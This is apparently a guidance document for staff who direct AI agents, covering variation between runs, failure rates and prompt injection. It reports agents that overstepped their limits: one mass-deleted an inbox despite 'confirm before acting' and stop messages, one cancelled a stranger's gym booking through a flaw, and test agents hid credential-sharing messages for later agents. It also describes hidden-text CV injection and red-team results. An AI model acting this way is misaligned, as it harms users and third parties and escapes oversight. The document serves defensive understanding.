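# Security guidance for staff who direct AI agents

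## What does a person decide when they hand a task to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps after a person describes the result they want. It can read a mailbox, fill in a spreadsheet, book a meeting or send a message in that person's name. Programmers adopted agents early, and companies now sell them to office staff who don't write code, in products such as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Employers have long told staff how to handle email, passwords and company data safely. Agents complicate that guidance because they now do some of the things staff were told to do carefully.

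It is hard to know how many people work this way. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of US employees, found that in August 2026 16% used AI at work daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week, but it counts every kind of AI, including a quick question to a chatbot. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

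A chatbot, the more familiar product, only answers. If someone pastes a job application into a chatbot and asks whether the candidate qualifies, they get a paragraph back, and nothing else in the company changes until they act on it. Microsoft says that in chat the user writes a prompt, reviews the response and chooses the next move, while with Cowork the user can step away and return to a completed result. The difference is becoming harder to see on screen. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that the company has begun to merge its chatbot and its agent behind one message box, so the same box may return an answer or start a task.

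### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The model's output determines what the agent does, but that output is only text, so the model cannot open an email by itself.

An AI agent acts through tools, which are functions it can call, such as searching a mailbox, sending a message or deleting a file. The agent's developers give the model a written description of each tool. When the model writes a properly formed call to a tool, ordinary software around the model runs it and returns the result as text. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes most agents as little more than a model using tools in a loop, where the result of each step informs the next.

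At each step, the model works from its context, which is all the text available to it: instructions, documents, tool results and earlier conversation. The context usually grows as the task goes on, so an email the agent opened at the third step may still be there at the ninth, alongside the original request.

A permission, unlike an instruction, is a technical grant that lets an agent read or change something. Someone may ask an agent to look only at this week's job applications, but if that person has connected the whole mailbox, the agent can read all of it. Anthropic runs its agent's work in an isolated environment on its servers. It says this isolation protects the user's computer but does not change what the agent can read or do through the access the user has granted.

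The last term, "run", means one execution of a task by an agent, from the request to the end. If someone makes the same request on two Mondays, those are two runs.

Real systems often have more parts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber agencies wrote together, also lists memory and planning as components and notes that some agents can create other agents to do some of the work.

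Older office automation also carries out a series of steps, so it is easy to confuse with an agent. Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if a programmer has fixed its path in advance, even if a language model does some of the work. A recruitment workflow might take every email with a certain subject line, copy the sender's name into a spreadsheet and send back a standard acknowledgement, always in that order. In an agent, the model directs its own steps and tool use. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will need, so nobody can list beforehand everything the agent will do.

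### One task, from request to report

In an invented case, a recruitment coordinator at a distribution company is hiring a warehouse supervisor. Applications arrive by email with a CV attached, and the coordinator tracks candidates in a spreadsheet. The coordinator asks an agent to go through the week's applications, add every candidate to the spreadsheet, and invite anyone with two years' supervisory experience to an interview next Tuesday or Wednesday.

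The agent's software first assembles a context from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the coordinator's request. From this the model produces a call to the mailbox search tool. The software runs the search and adds the result, a list of 34 messages, to the context. The model then produces a call to open the first message, and another to open its attachment. The CV shows three years in charge of a night shift, so the model produces a call that adds a row to the spreadsheet and marks the candidate for interview.

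The loop continues through the other 33. Some raise points the request did not cover. One applicant led a team of volunteers, which may or may not count as supervisory experience. Another would prefer a different job at the same company. The model decides how to handle both using whatever is in its context.

Before sending invitations, the agent pauses and shows an approval request, a prompt for a person to allow or refuse an action. In Microsoft's product, according to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, the request for an email displays the full message with buttons to send or cancel it. The coordinator approves 11 invitations. At the end of the run, the model briefly reports that 34 applications were processed, 11 candidates were invited and two were left for the coordinator to consider. Microsoft's product also keeps a step-by-step log and a list of the files the agent made, which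 the coordinator may or may not open.

The coordinator has typed one request, looked at 11 invitations and read one report, without opening a single application.

Products already on sale can do everything in this case. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) lists sending email, creating spreadsheets, scheduling meetings and searching for information across the company among the things its agent does. It also describes tasks triggered by events, such as an email arriving. The coordinator could therefore have each new application start its own run without anyone typing a request, perhaps while nobody is at the desk.

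### Who builds the agent and who directs it

The coordinator directs this agent but did not build it. A developer chose the model, wrote the standing instructions, defined the tools and set the conditions for stopping the loop, such as a maximum number of steps. Developers can fix an agent in ways its users cannot. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder. The company changed the tool to always require the full location, and the mistakes stopped. If the coordinator's agent keeps misreading dates on CVs, the coordinator cannot redesign its tools but can reword the request, take away some access, check the dates by hand or stop using the agent for that job.

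An administrator between the two decides which features staff across the company may switch on. The division is also blurred because products now invite users to do some of the configuring. Microsoft lets each user add up to 50 custom skills, and Anthropic lets users write instructions that apply to every task. A coordinator who writes such an instruction once affects every later run, including ones that have nothing to do with recruitment.

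### The five decisions

A person who hands a task to an AI agent decides which task to delegate, which access to grant, which material to supply, which actions to approve, and when to stop and report. Microsoft tells users, "Cowork carries out the work; you make the decisions," but that is true of only some decisions. The model decided how to count the volunteer leader, and nobody asked the coordinator.

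A person who hands a task to an agent also decides how much of the work to include. The coordinator could give the agent the spreadsheet and write the invitations personally, or hand over both. The wording of the instruction affects how much the model has to decide. "Invite suitable candidates" leaves it to work out what "suitable" means, while stating a minimum of two years leaves it fewer decisions, though it must still decide how to treat the volunteer leader.

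Access is what the agent can reach while it does the task. Reading the applications, changing the spreadsheet and sending email from the coordinator's account are different powers, and sending email affects people outside the company. Products differ in how much access the agent has at the start. Microsoft's agent draws on the user's emails, meetings, files, chats and calendar, within the organisation's limits, so a coordinator who uses it begins with wide access. In Anthropic's product, the user connects folders and outside services individually.

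The material is what the agent works from. The coordinator may attach the job description and point to a folder of CVs, but the agent also finds material itself. Microsoft's agent looks beyond the files a user points it to, and Anthropic's can start a task with information saved from the same person's earlier chats. In recruitment, most of the material comes from strangers, and one of them may have planted text in a CV to make the agent follow their instructions instead of the coordinator's. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

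What a person is asked to approve depends a good deal on settings that someone chose earlier. Microsoft's pages differ on how much comes up for approval. The Microsoft overview tells users that they approve each action before it happens, while its training page limits this to sensitive actions, which "typically" pause. If the training page is right, the coordinator would be asked about the invitations but probably not the 34 new rows. The approval dialog also lets users always allow similar actions for the rest of the conversation. A coordinator who chooses this at the second invitation will not be asked about the other nine.

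Anthropic gives users three modes for approving an agent's actions. In Manual, the agent pauses for approval unless the user has chosen to always allow the tool it is using. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions, and the agent continues unless the check flags one as risky. In Skip, the agent acts without checks or pauses, except that it asks before using tools the user has marked as always needing approval. Auto is becoming the default for individual and small-team subscriptions, and Manual is the default for large enterprises, so many people will have a mode they did not choose.

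A person can decide to stop the agent at any point. The user of Microsoft's agent can pause it after its current step, interrupt it mid-step, or cancel the task. Stopping doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an invitation to the wrong person, so reporting is part of the same decision. The product has a stop button, but the coordinator also has to know whom to tell, and only the employer can decide that.

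For a task that runs on a schedule, or whenever an email arrives, the coordinator makes most of these choices once, and they still apply to runs weeks later. A run may reach an approval request when nobody is there to answer, and Anthropic warns that a scheduled task may wait for the answer or finish without the tool. The user is still responsible for these runs, at least in Microsoft's view, since *Get started with Cowork* tells users that they are responsible for the actions the agent takes on their behalf.

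### What security training has taught

Security awareness training teaches staff to recognise and report security threats, traditionally through courses and simulated phishing (harmless imitations of criminals' fraudulent emails). Its content has been fairly stable. *Top Tips for Staff*, a free course from the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes less than 30 minutes and covers strong passwords, securing devices, phishing and reporting incidents. *Building a Cybersecurity and Privacy Learning Program* (2024), written for US federal agencies by the national standards institute, NIST, suggests a longer list that adds data handling, remote access and protecting personal information.

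The training assumes that a person reads the message and does the clicking, and its exercises show this most clearly. In the phishing exercise that NIST describes, the organisation sends all staff a "tricky" email and counts who clicks the link or opens the attachment and who reports the message. An older NCSC announcement calls staff an organisation's "frontline defence", which fits a workplace where a fraudulent message has to get past somebody's judgement before it can do anything. Spam filters processed messages before anyone saw them, but whatever got through reached a person.

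A person who hands a task to an AI agent may no longer make the security decisions within it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists opening messages, downloading files and submitting credentials among the actions that people once controlled and agents now perform. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) distinguishes an agent that acts on email from a model that advises a person on whether a message is safe and leaves the decision to them. Its experiments test language models on ordinary phishing emails written to deceive people, much like the tests staff used to take. In the example, a well-trained coordinator reading the 34 applications might have noticed a fraudulent email's odd sender address, but a coordinator who uses an agent sees a new row in a spreadsheet.

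Security trainers have begun to address AI. NIST includes "Using AI or other enterprise tools" among ten example topics for all staff, though a second list in the same document, of popular topics for this audience, covers subjects such as phishing and the disposal of old phones but not AI. Of the coordinator's five decisions, the traditional topics help most with stopping and reporting, since someone who has learned to report a strange email promptly can report a strange run in much the same way. Training on data handling helps somewhat with deciding which material to supply. Most office staff did not have to choose tasks for a program, grant it access or judge its approval requests when these courses took shape.

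## Why can the same request give different results, and what does that do to fixed rules?

The recruitment coordinator makes the same request on two Mondays. On the first, the agent leaves out a candidate who has only led volunteers. On the second, it invites someone with much the same CV to an interview. People don't expect this from office software, because a checked spreadsheet formula keeps giving the same answer for the same cells. Many workplace rules implicitly depend on that consistency. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents are different: "Even when prompts appear identical, agents may generate different actions."

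Their guidance attributes the variation to randomness in the model, differences in context, and changes in the agent's surroundings. Engineers have documented two more causes, rounding in the computer's arithmetic and updates to the model. A company willing to pay could remove some of these causes, but not all.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, often by a random draw in which a token with a probability of 20% comes up about one time in five. It adds that token to the context, and the model scores the next position.

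*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for managers and researchers, gives the example of a customer-support agent choosing among four next steps. With the scores assumed in the example, the agent looks up the order 63.7% of the time, passes the case to a colleague 20.2% of the time, asks the customer to clarify 14.2% of the time and refuses 1.9% of the time. The example is simplified by treating each step as one token. A setting called temperature changes these odds while the scores stay the same. Halving it cuts refusals to about 0.1%, and doubling it raises them to 7.9%.

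When a chatbot draws a different token, usually only the wording of its answer changes. An agent may instead call a different tool and get a different result to work from, so two runs that began identically can end very differently. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a database query selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another, so a small change in the query changes which customers it returns.

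Random draws can be repeated because the software takes its random numbers from an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. If the seed, the model, the context and the computing conditions all match, the output matches too. Some commercial providers let developers set a seed but may promise only to try to reproduce the output, because the systems behind the service can change.

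The same request can give different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, tested this by giving one model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

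The results differ because of rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a one followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0 because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A company that serves a model to many users processes their requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one scores higher.

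Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The change makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the better of two repeatable versions. The coordinator can't choose between speed and repeatability, because that decision is up to whoever runs the servers.

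*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) reports that the same prompt can still give different text at temperature zero, depending on whether the server handles it alone or in a batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors also changes answers. The effect was worst in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because a small early difference has more text in which to grow.

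Even a repeatable model can give different results if its context differs. The coordinator types the same sentence on both Mondays, but by the second the agent may have saved more notes from earlier chats, or an administrator may have changed its list of tools. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this isn't really a repeated request, although it looks the same to the person who typed it. When a long run fills the context, some agents also compress the earlier part to make room, and what they keep may vary.

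The agent's surroundings also change, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this. Web pages change, colleagues edit shared files, and a mailbox search that returned 34 applications last week may time out this week and return 20. A time-out can also make the agent's software retry or switch to a fallback.

Finally, the provider may replace the model or alter the software that runs it without renaming the product. An update can change everyone's results on the same day. A team that tested an agent carefully in March may be using a different model in October.

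Hydari and Iqbal sort these causes without measuring how much each contributes. For office work, changes in the material probably matter more than rounding. Hydari and Iqbal also separate variation in wording from variation in action, which helps a person who has to judge whether two runs differed. Two runs on the same 34 applications may take the same actions but produce quite different reports, or send different invitations but produce almost identical reports. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording the whole run, including the tool calls and their results, because the final answer often doesn't show where the run diverged.

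### What a small failure rate adds up to

Variation means that a task can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday with nobody having done anything differently. The useful question is therefore how often it fails. Suppose that each run has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and that runs don't affect one another. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, the chance that *n* runs in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so the chance of at least one failure is

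1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent fails on 1% of runs, the chance of at least one failure in 200 independent runs is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. On average, two of the 200 runs will fail. A coordinator who uses the agent once each working day reaches 200 runs in about ten months, and a team of ten people who each do the same reaches 200 in four weeks.

| Chance of failure per run | At least one failure in 30 runs | In 200 runs | In 1,000 runs |
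|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 26% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same calculation applies to the steps within a run. If each step has a 0.1% chance of going wrong and a task takes 100 steps, about one run in ten contains a mistake. How much that matters depends on the mistake. Two wrong dates in a spreadsheet over ten months are a nuisance, but two emails that send one candidate's medical details to another are a breach the company may have to report.

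In practice nobody knows *p*, so people estimate it from experience. Someone who has watched an agent do a job 30 times without a fault will probably feel sure of it. But an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure, and one that fails 10% of the time still has about a 4% chance. To find which failure rates a clean record rules out, statisticians usually solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the failure rate that would produce *n* clean runs only 5% of the time. For 30 runs, that rate is 9.5%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs, and ruling out 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same rate.

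Few staff will run a task 299 times before they trust it. A company that handles thousands of runs can pool its records, as long as someone notices and records the failures.

### When the runs are not independent

The formula assumes that each run fails independently with the same probability, but real runs often share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model update breaks the coordinator's task for all of the next 200 runs, and otherwise nothing goes wrong. The average number of failures is still two, but the chance of at least one failure falls from 87% to 1%. If the update does break the task, all 200 runs fail, even if spot checks had found nothing for months.

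Shared material has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the agent misreads dates in the layout that one recruitment agency uses, it will fail on every CV from that agency and succeed on the others. A tester could see thirty clean runs and miss the problem because none included such a CV. Hydari and Iqbal therefore suggest two kinds of test. A tester should replay a failed run with the same context and recorded tool results to find out why it went wrong. The tester should also measure many runs under the conditions the agent will actually meet to find out how often they go wrong.

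One run can also change the next. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an extreme case inside OpenAI, where agents in a testing system found they could leave messages for later agents and used them to pass on login credentials and ways of breaking into systems. Researchers dealing with a server outage unknowingly wiped the messages, and within two days the agents had found another channel. In a more ordinary case, an agent might write a wrong start date into a shared spreadsheet, and the following week's run would treat it as correct.

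The odds of failure may also differ between trial and use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that current methods for evaluating agents can be sensitive to small changes of wording and capture only part of real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. An attacker who plants text in a CV will choose the wording most likely to work, so runs on such CVs have their own failure rate. Runs without failures on a test inbox indicate how high the failure rate on that inbox could be, but applying that figure to another inbox takes some judgement.

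### An inbox deleted against instructions

Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost a large number of emails in this way in February 2026. Yue was trying out OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's computer and can act in their email, calendar and messaging apps. It had managed a test inbox well for weeks and gained Yue's trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. If that period amounted to 20 clean runs, the record would still have been consistent with a true failure rate of 14%, and it would have covered only the test inbox.

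Yue had told the agent to "confirm before acting". The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the agent began mass-deleting messages from Yue's inbox anyway, and carried on while Yue messaged it to stop. The software developer Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the agent running commands labelled a "nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

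Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier part of a session when the context gets too full. In this case, the software lost the instruction to confirm. The press accounts are based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, so the deletion is more certain than the cause.

The instruction was text in the context, stored alongside the emails and just as easy to lose. The permission to delete was a software setting, and the compaction did not change it. Afterward, the agent still had all its original permissions but no longer had the instruction meant to restrain it.

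Keeping the sentence in view would have helped, but it would not have guaranteed that the agent followed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents built on language models may bypass even their system's standing instructions when these conflict with a goal. Yue's instruction also relied on the model to ask the question at the right moment. The agencies recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

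An enforced control would have prevented the deletions, however many delete commands the model wrote. Yue could have connected the mailbox with permission to read and label messages but not to delete them, or the software could have held every deletion until someone pressed a button. Yue finally stopped the agent with a control of this kind, by going to the computer and shutting down the programs that ran it. The messages from the phone had only given the model more text to read.

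### A gym place by an unforeseen route

Yue had foreseen the danger and written a rule against it, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing a rule in advance for the case that ABC News reported in Australia on 10 August 2026.

A man identified as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, was experimenting with OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude model and asked it to book a popular morning class at his gym. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the agent reported that it had secured places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the first-place person's reservation and gave the slot to Andrew. When he asked it to put the stranger back, it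 replied that it could not and that the person would have to rejoin at the end of the list. Andrew then had the agent write to the gym's software supplier about the flaw.

Accounts differ on what Andrew asked for. Axios says he told the agent to move him up the list, and IBTimes UK says he asked whether he could move up. If the second is right, the agent treated a question as an order. In either version, he had not asked it to remove anybody. In a statement the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the agent had achieved the task in a way the user had not explicitly approved. It cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that meets the letter of a goal but defeats its purpose. The joint guidance had already given an office example, in which an agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might switch off security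 updates because they require restarts.

Andrew gave a normal instruction, and the agent chose to carry it out by cancelling a stranger's place. Axios describes the same pattern across dozens of AI breaches, in which people set the objective and agents improvised the method. Randomness has little to do with this, since a perfectly repeatable agent in the same situation would have cancelled the same person's place every time. Removing the variation would make such a failure easier to reproduce and investigate, but no less likely.

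The usual advice would not have caught it either. In its statement, the Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and most people would put booking a gym class in that category. It also advises that a person review what the agent does, particularly when the agent deals with outside services or other users, which fits this case better. A rule against affecting other people without asking would have covered the cancellation without anyone needing to know about the flaw, but that rule, like Yue's, would still have been only a sentence in the agent's context.

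The gym had also relied on a written rule, a limit shown on its website for how far ahead members could book, which the booking system did not enforce. Human members had presumably kept to the limit because the website gave them no easy way around it. IBTimes UK adds that Australia's computer offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, which is hard to apply when the person asked only for a place in a class. It reported no charges.

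### Which rules does variation undermine?

Workplace rules about agents can still work despite this variation, but the effect depends on the kind of rule. Some rules ask a person to recognise a bad input, some tell the agent in words what to do, and some are limits that software enforces. Variation weakens the instructions to the agent most and the software limits least.

The rule "Do not open attachments from senders you don't know" depends on a person recognising a bad input. It assumes that an attachment which looks wrong may do harm and that an ordinary one will not, but with agents an ordinary one can. An honest CV that was processed correctly on Monday can lead to a wrong invitation on Tuesday, so looking at the CV would have told the coordinator little. Neither Yue nor Andrew had a fraudulent message to spot. The rule also requires someone to see the input, and the coordinator never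 opened the applications. It is still useful where people choose what to give the agent. If the coordinator notices a fake CV and removes it from the folder, no later run can read it there.

A rule written to the agent, such as "confirm before acting", makes a violation less likely but does not rule it out. The model processes the rule along with everything else in its context, and its output usually follows the rule. To use invented figures, suppose that an agent sends an email too early in 5% of runs, and that a clear instruction cuts this to 0.5%. Over 200 runs, the average number of early emails falls from ten to one, so the instruction is worth including. But the chance of at least one early email falls only from near certainty to 63%. People who write such instructions tend to judge them by whether they worked the last few times, which is weak evidence of how they will hold up over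 hundreds of runs.

Because results vary between runs, it is also hard to notice when an agent has lost an instruction. The coordinator may have typed it weeks ago, and the agent's report may not show that a later run went ahead without it. Repeating the instruction in each request helps a little, but the agent can still lose it when a long run's context is compressed.

A limit enforced by software is the closest thing to a fixed rule that agents allow, because it does not depend on what the model writes. If the coordinator's agent has no permission to send email, no random draw, rounding error, lost instruction or new model version will make it send one. As long as the software works as intended, the failure rate for that action is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of runs.

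Such limits can have gaps, as the gym's system shows, where a developer left out a check. A deny list, which names forbidden actions, stops only the actions someone thought to list, so an agent that cannot delete a spreadsheet may still be able to overwrite every cell in it. An allow list, which names permitted actions and blocks the rest, is better at stopping unexpected actions, but the agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated one can give an agent more access than anybody intended. Results also still vary within the limits. An agent allowed to edit the candidate spreadsheet may enter a different wrong date each week, and no permission setting can check whether a date is correct.

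### Why firm prohibitions still help

The agencies that warn of unpredictable agents also recommend giving them explicit "do-not-do" rules. The same joint guidance includes hard constraints, such as deny lists, and limits that agents cannot override. The agencies evidently see written rules as one layer of protection among several. They give no measurements of how much these rules reduce failures, so the recommendation is based more on reasoning than on data.

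There is a fairly good case for broad prohibitions over narrow ones. The guidance describes misread intentions as a common risk, and says that ambiguous or poorly defined tasks can lead to unexpected behaviour. For example, "Sort out my waiting list place" leaves the method open. Adding "do not change or cancel anything that belongs to someone else" rules out a whole class of methods, including some the writer has never thought of. A list of specific forbidden steps would miss any that nobody foresaw. The drawback is that the model has to judge what belongs to someone else, and it may judge differently from one run to the next.

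Variation between runs does not weaken prohibitions on what people do before the agent starts. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. An employer might put this to staff as "never connect the payroll system to an agent". If staff follow that rule, the agent has no payroll connection to use in any run, whatever the model produces. The rule can still fail if people don't know about it or ignore it.

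Telling an agent what not to do also helps where a software limit already exists. Axios notes that agents that met a barrier kept looking for another way through. If the coordinator's agent has no permission to send email but can use a calendar tool, it might invite the candidates by creating meetings, since the calendar sends its own notifications. The instruction "Do not contact any candidate in any way" covers the calendar too and makes this workaround less likely, while the missing permission ensures that the agent at least can't send email itself.

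## How can something an agent reads change what it does?

Nobody wanted Yue's emails deleted or a stranger's gym place cancelled, but people can also misdirect an agent on purpose by planting text for it to read. This is called prompt injection. Specialists call it "indirect" when the text reaches the model through a document, an email or a web page. Office staff are most likely to meet this kind, because so much of what they give an agent comes from other people. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for planted text that leads an agent to take harmful actions.

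Suppose one of the recruitment coordinator's 34 applicants has added a paragraph to a CV in white text on a white page, instructing any AI system that reads the file to mark the candidate as suitable. A person who opened the CV would not see the paragraph. The agent opens the attachment with a tool, and such tools often return only a file's plain text, without colours or letter sizes. The hidden paragraph then looks much like the applicant's work history in the agent's context.

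The context now holds a stranger's paragraph as well as the coordinator's request, and the model calculates its next tokens from all of it. Usually the agent still judges the CV as the coordinator asked. Sometimes the paragraph changes the calculation enough that the model writes a tool call marking the candidate for interview. The software runs that call like any other because the agent has permission to edit the spreadsheet.

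The applicant, who had no access to the company's systems, got text in front of an agent that did, without stealing a password or installing a program. That text stays in the agent's context as the run continues, so it may also affect how the agent treats later candidates.

The same paragraph could do more harm than getting someone an interview. It could ask the agent to send the other candidates' details to an outside address, and an agent that can send email might do it.

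### Why developers could fix SQL injection

David C, technical director for platforms research at the NCSC, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection's resemblance to SQL injection, an older problem, misleads many security engineers. The article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, uses a CV with hidden text as an example.

Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A website that lets people look up an applicant by surname might build its command by joining the programmer's text, "find the applicant whose surname is", to whatever the visitor typed. The database receives a single string and works out which parts of it are commands. If the visitor typed a command instead of a surname, the database may carry it out, so a search box can let a stranger read or change everything in the database.

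Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank where the surname belongs, and supplies the surname separately. The database interprets the command without looking at the surname, so it can compare the surname with the ones it holds but cannot execute it. Nobody has to recognise a malicious surname, however inventive the attacker is. Developers were slow to adopt these queries. Engineers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010, but they are now rare.

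A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A developer can put a label around the CV to mark it as data, and this helps, but the label is also made of tokens and only shifts the probabilities. David C makes the same point about training a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Both methods try to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't distinguish between them, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

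The difficulty comes partly from the job, as well as from the model. The agent has to understand a CV and act on what it says, whereas a database can store a surname without understanding it. Three years in charge of a night shift should lead to an invitation. A note that the applicant can only come on Wednesday should decide the day of the interview, even though it is a request from a stranger. An agent that ignored every request in its material would be safer but worse at arranging interviews.

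David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be led to use its power on behalf of someone who has less. Here, the applicant cannot edit the company's spreadsheet but gets the agent to do it. In ordinary software, developers can fix this by having the program check whose request it is carrying out. But the tool call that marks the applicant for interview doesn't include a record of which words in the context produced it, so the software can't make that check. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises companies to plan for some attacks succeeding.

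Software around the model can still limit what a successful attack does. David C considers designs of this kind more important than keeping malicious text away from the model, and points to examples including one that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. These designs are part of the question of how much access an agent should have.

The argument is about how current models work, and David C hedges it with "may" and "a good chance". It is a reason to expect that some attacks will always get through, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many.

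### A competition to hijack agents

The best public evidence on this comes from a three-week competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The AI security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

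The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used the kind of tools an office assistant uses, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had an ordinary task, a place where the attacker could put text, and a harmful action the attacker wanted the agent to take. The harmful action always resembled the work the agent was already doing. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the wording of one marketing email in the inbox and has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

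For most scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final message. An attack usually counted as successful only if that message also gave the user no hint of it, so the results are relevant to whether the person in charge can tell that something has gone wrong.

Every model was vulnerable to at least some attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The organisers think their coding scenarios may have been easier to resist because they came from real transcripts, which resemble the models' safety training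 data.

The attackers did not run out of ideas, even with a success rate of only 0.5%. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the test ended. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, which exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others too. The organisers took 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models in the competition, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Hardly any attacks that had worked against the weakest models worked on the strongest. CAISI, which helped with the analysis, reports the same pattern. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker therefore may not need to know which product a company uses.

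Buying a cleverer model does not reliably protect against attacks. Across the 13 models, the organisers found only a weak link between scores on a hard science test and resistance to attack, and it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on that test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. The organisers think resistance depends more on how each developer trains its models.

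The organisers describe their rates, with good reason, as an upper bound on what a single attack can do. Participants could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to cause. A job applicant would have to guess both the coordinator's request and the agent's tools. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally stand between users and the model, and most of the models ran without the written reasoning that many products now use.

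The bound is looser than it sounds. It covers one piece of text and one turn by the agent, whereas a patient attacker could send a second email that builds on the first. The count of attempts also includes beginners' experiments, so a skilled attacker's success rate could be higher. An attack that had worked once often failed when the organisers repeated it on the same model, because results vary between runs. A company therefore learns little from seeing a known attack fail once on its agent.

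### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the best new ones do better. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It draws its attacks from competitions like this one and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. For prompt injection, it gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks on an agent succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's models did best, with Anthropic's close behind, and that a model from Nvidia did worst. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure for Moonshot's current model.

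| Model | Gave way within 15 attacks | Equivalent chance per attack |
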